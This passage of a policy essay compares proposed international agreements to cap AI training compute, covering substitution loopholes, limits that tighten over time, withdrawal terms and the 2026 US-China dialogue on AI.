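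Substitution is the best-supported warning from the naval and missile cases, and the draft has several rules to guard against it. Further training after the main run counts towards a developer's total. A low-precision operation counts as a full one, so a developer cannot shrink that total by using simpler arithmetic. Owners may not split up a group of chips or rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring. Scher and colleagues also warn that a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers towards other kinds of AI "so that they can race ahead toward superintelligence".

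The draft is still weaker in two places. It restricts training much more than the running of finished models, although developers increasingly improve results by letting a model reason for longer. Controls on running models would be more intrusive, and Scher and colleagues hope to avoid them by stopping training early. The draft also allows exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that officials consider safe, some of them above the main limit, which would give companies a reason to describe a general-purpose system as a medical one.

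The research ban is the hardest part to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and propose relying on interviews, intelligence and whistleblower protections. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how much a government can hide in laboratories. But leaving research unrestricted would repeat the central mistake of SALT I, because better algorithms can multiply what each permitted training run produces, as MIRVs multiplied the warheads on each permitted launcher.

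### Tightening the limit over time

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a limit on computing power would have to fall by two-thirds each year to hold AI capability constant. This would soon become impractical for monitored chips. A threshold equal to 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three, so inspectors would have to monitor single chips and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues give this as their main reason for restricting research.

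A published schedule would still help for the first few years. A company that expected next year's limit to be lower would have less reason to invest in reaching this year's, just as Congress hesitated to pay for ships that a later treaty might scrap.

The draft does not set a schedule for lowering its limits. Its technical body can lower them at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it, and the United States and China each have a veto there. If either vetoes the change, the old limit returns. If the limit instead fell every year unless both governments voted to keep it, a government that wanted a higher limit would gain less from delay. Such a rule would also be harder to negotiate, because each government would be agreeing to cuts without yet knowing what it would have to give up.

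Finke's plan would instead raise the cap in steps as conditions are met. South Korea's missiles grew each time the United States loosened the limits on them, and AI developers who expected an increase could likewise have larger training runs ready for it. This isn't necessarily a problem if each increase follows a real improvement in safety. But Finke expects companies to work hard to meet whatever condition the agreement states, whether or not doing so achieves the condition's purpose, so the condition could become a target too.

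He gives an example of how hard it is to write a good condition. In one safety test, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An agreement that had accepted the first result as proof of safety would have loosened its limit too early.

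### Leaving the agreement

The two plans differ most on withdrawal.

| | Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Finke's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Five years, with a possible two more |
| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 4 months |
| Grounds | Extraordinary events that threaten supreme national interests | Extraordinary events |
| Further terms for a state that leaves | Gives up or destroys large groups of chips and chipmaking equipment | None proposed |

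Finke's four-month withdrawal period is meant to let members leave before a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips can catch up. He bases it on the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far, which took about four months. The period is fairly short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

A short notice period for withdrawal protects a member against outsiders but exposes it to other members. A government with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, so four months' notice might give others too little time to negotiate or impose sanctions. The Washington treaty required two years' notice, which gave the other powers time to make their own plans.

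The draft addresses the danger by requiring a departing state to hand over its chips. It also lets other states use sabotage or, as a last resort, military force against a country trying to build superintelligence, even after it has left the agreement. These terms would remove most of the advantage of staying near the cap and waiting for the agreement to end, but they would also make governments reluctant to sign. Scher and colleagues admit that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

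A fixed end date seems the worst choice for a limit that developers can prepare to exceed. Finke himself rates time limits low for accuracy (how well they track whether the danger has passed), but he recommends one because governments have used them often and can easily tell when the date has arrived. An agreement that continued until its members agreed to change it would give developers less to plan around. But either large power could then block a change long after the danger had passed.

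### The US-China dialogue

Neither plan is close to adoption. In September 2026 the White House said that the United States and China would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, so the dialogue's name does not mean that the two governments are discussing a ban on superintelligence in the narrower sense.

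Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue's aims before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the aims are to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a channel for the two sides to warn each other of serious incidents. None of these aims limits training or capability.

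Bessent said after the 19 November meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA notes that the understanding appeared in no written statement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (cited in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

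Scher and colleagues' path to a full agreement begins with much the same steps. The first stage includes a joint declaration by the two heads of state on uses of AI to avoid, and the second adds secure lines of communication and advance notice of large training runs. Limits come only in the third stage. The Shenzhen understanding and the planned incident channel fit the early stages. Advance notice of training runs would be a better sign of progress, because both governments would have to agree on a size threshold and how to measure runs against it.

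Other signs point away from a cap. At the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports, and Bessent said American companies must keep their technological lead. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough and the dispute over chip exports continued, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
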